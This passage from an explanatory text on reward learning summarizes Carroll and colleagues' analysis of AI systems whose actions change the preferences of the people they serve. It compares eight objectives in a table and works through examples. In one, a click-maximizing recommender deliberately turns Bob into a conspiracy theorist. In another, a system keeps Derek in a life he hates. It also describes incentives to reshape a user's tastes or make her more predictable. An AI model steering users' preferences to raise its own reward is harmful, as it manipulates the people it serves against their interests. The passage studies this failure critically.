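where R⋆ is the reward she would have had without the assistant. The true behavioral model depends on the inferred reward, because the assistant acts on that reward and its actions affect her behavior. The equation can have several solutions even when her choices reveal her current reward exactly. The robustness theorems don't apply, since they compare f with a fixed g.

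One could fix the assistant's behavior, apply the theorems, and repeat this for every possible assistant. This would bound the distance between the inferred reward and the reward the person ends up with, but it would not show whether she should have ended up with that reward.

Carroll and colleagues model this situation by letting the AI system's actions affect the person's reward. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward the person could come to have. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he never wants to see them, but if the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them. The equations alone can't determine which of Bob's preferences the system should follow, since the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome.

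They compare eight answers to the question of which reward should count.

| Objective | What judges the AI's behavior | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's reward at each step | Favors making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The reward at the end | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Initial reward | The reward at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
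| Natural shifts | The rewards they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on those rewards |
| Constrained real-time reward | The reward at each step, with influence forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current reward, one step at a time | Limits capability and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | One reward chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
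| ParetoUD | Every reward the person could have | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already use some of these objectives implicitly. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time are closest to the real-time objective, because people click according to what they want at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 under Bob's original reward, but each later one scores 100 under his new reward. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore always turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

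They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible rewards, where the change is deterministic and permanent. If the person's average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. For example, suppose an assistant could replace the cyclist's taste for a drink worth 1 with a taste for a drink worth 1.5, with a one-time loss of 10 in reward. The extra 0.5 each morning would outweigh that loss after 20 mornings.

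Errors of scale don't change the ranking when the reward is fixed, but they matter here because the system compares totals calculated from two different rewards. If the cyclist's preferences stayed the same but she chose more consistently, with β rising from 1 to 1.5, a learner that assumed β = 1 throughout would infer that the value of her favorite drink had risen from 1 to 1.5. The assistant would then have a reason to make her choices more predictable, even though she would gain nothing.

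Fitting a reward at the start and then optimizing it corresponds to the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that this objective can create an incentive to influence people, even though it ignores later changes in their preferences. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, although by then his own reward for each step is −10. The same objective can lock in a preference in a case like Bob's. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later loses interest.

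Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because Bob would repeat the preference that the system had kept in place. The breakfast assistant has the same problem, since new data confirms a preference for whichever drink it has been serving.

Shortening a system's planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence, since a system that optimizes only one step cannot learn to carry out a ten-step plan. But clickbait works within a single step, and the loss of trust it causes appears only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive for harmful influence.

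ParetoUD, one of the proposed objectives, allows influence as long as the system's policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that cannot be improved under one of these rewards without doing worse under another. A tutoring system might pass if students approve of the result both before and after they learn. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

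Several of these objectives compare what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how the person's reward changes with the system and how it would have changed if the system had done nothing. Behavior recorded while the system is running doesn't show how the reward would have changed otherwise. In the breakfast example, a person who buys tea 57% of the time may always have preferred tea by 0.3, or may have preferred coffee by 0.2 until the assistant intervened. An observer could tell these cases apart by looking at purchases from before the assistant arrived, or by withholding the assistant from some people at random and comparing the groups.
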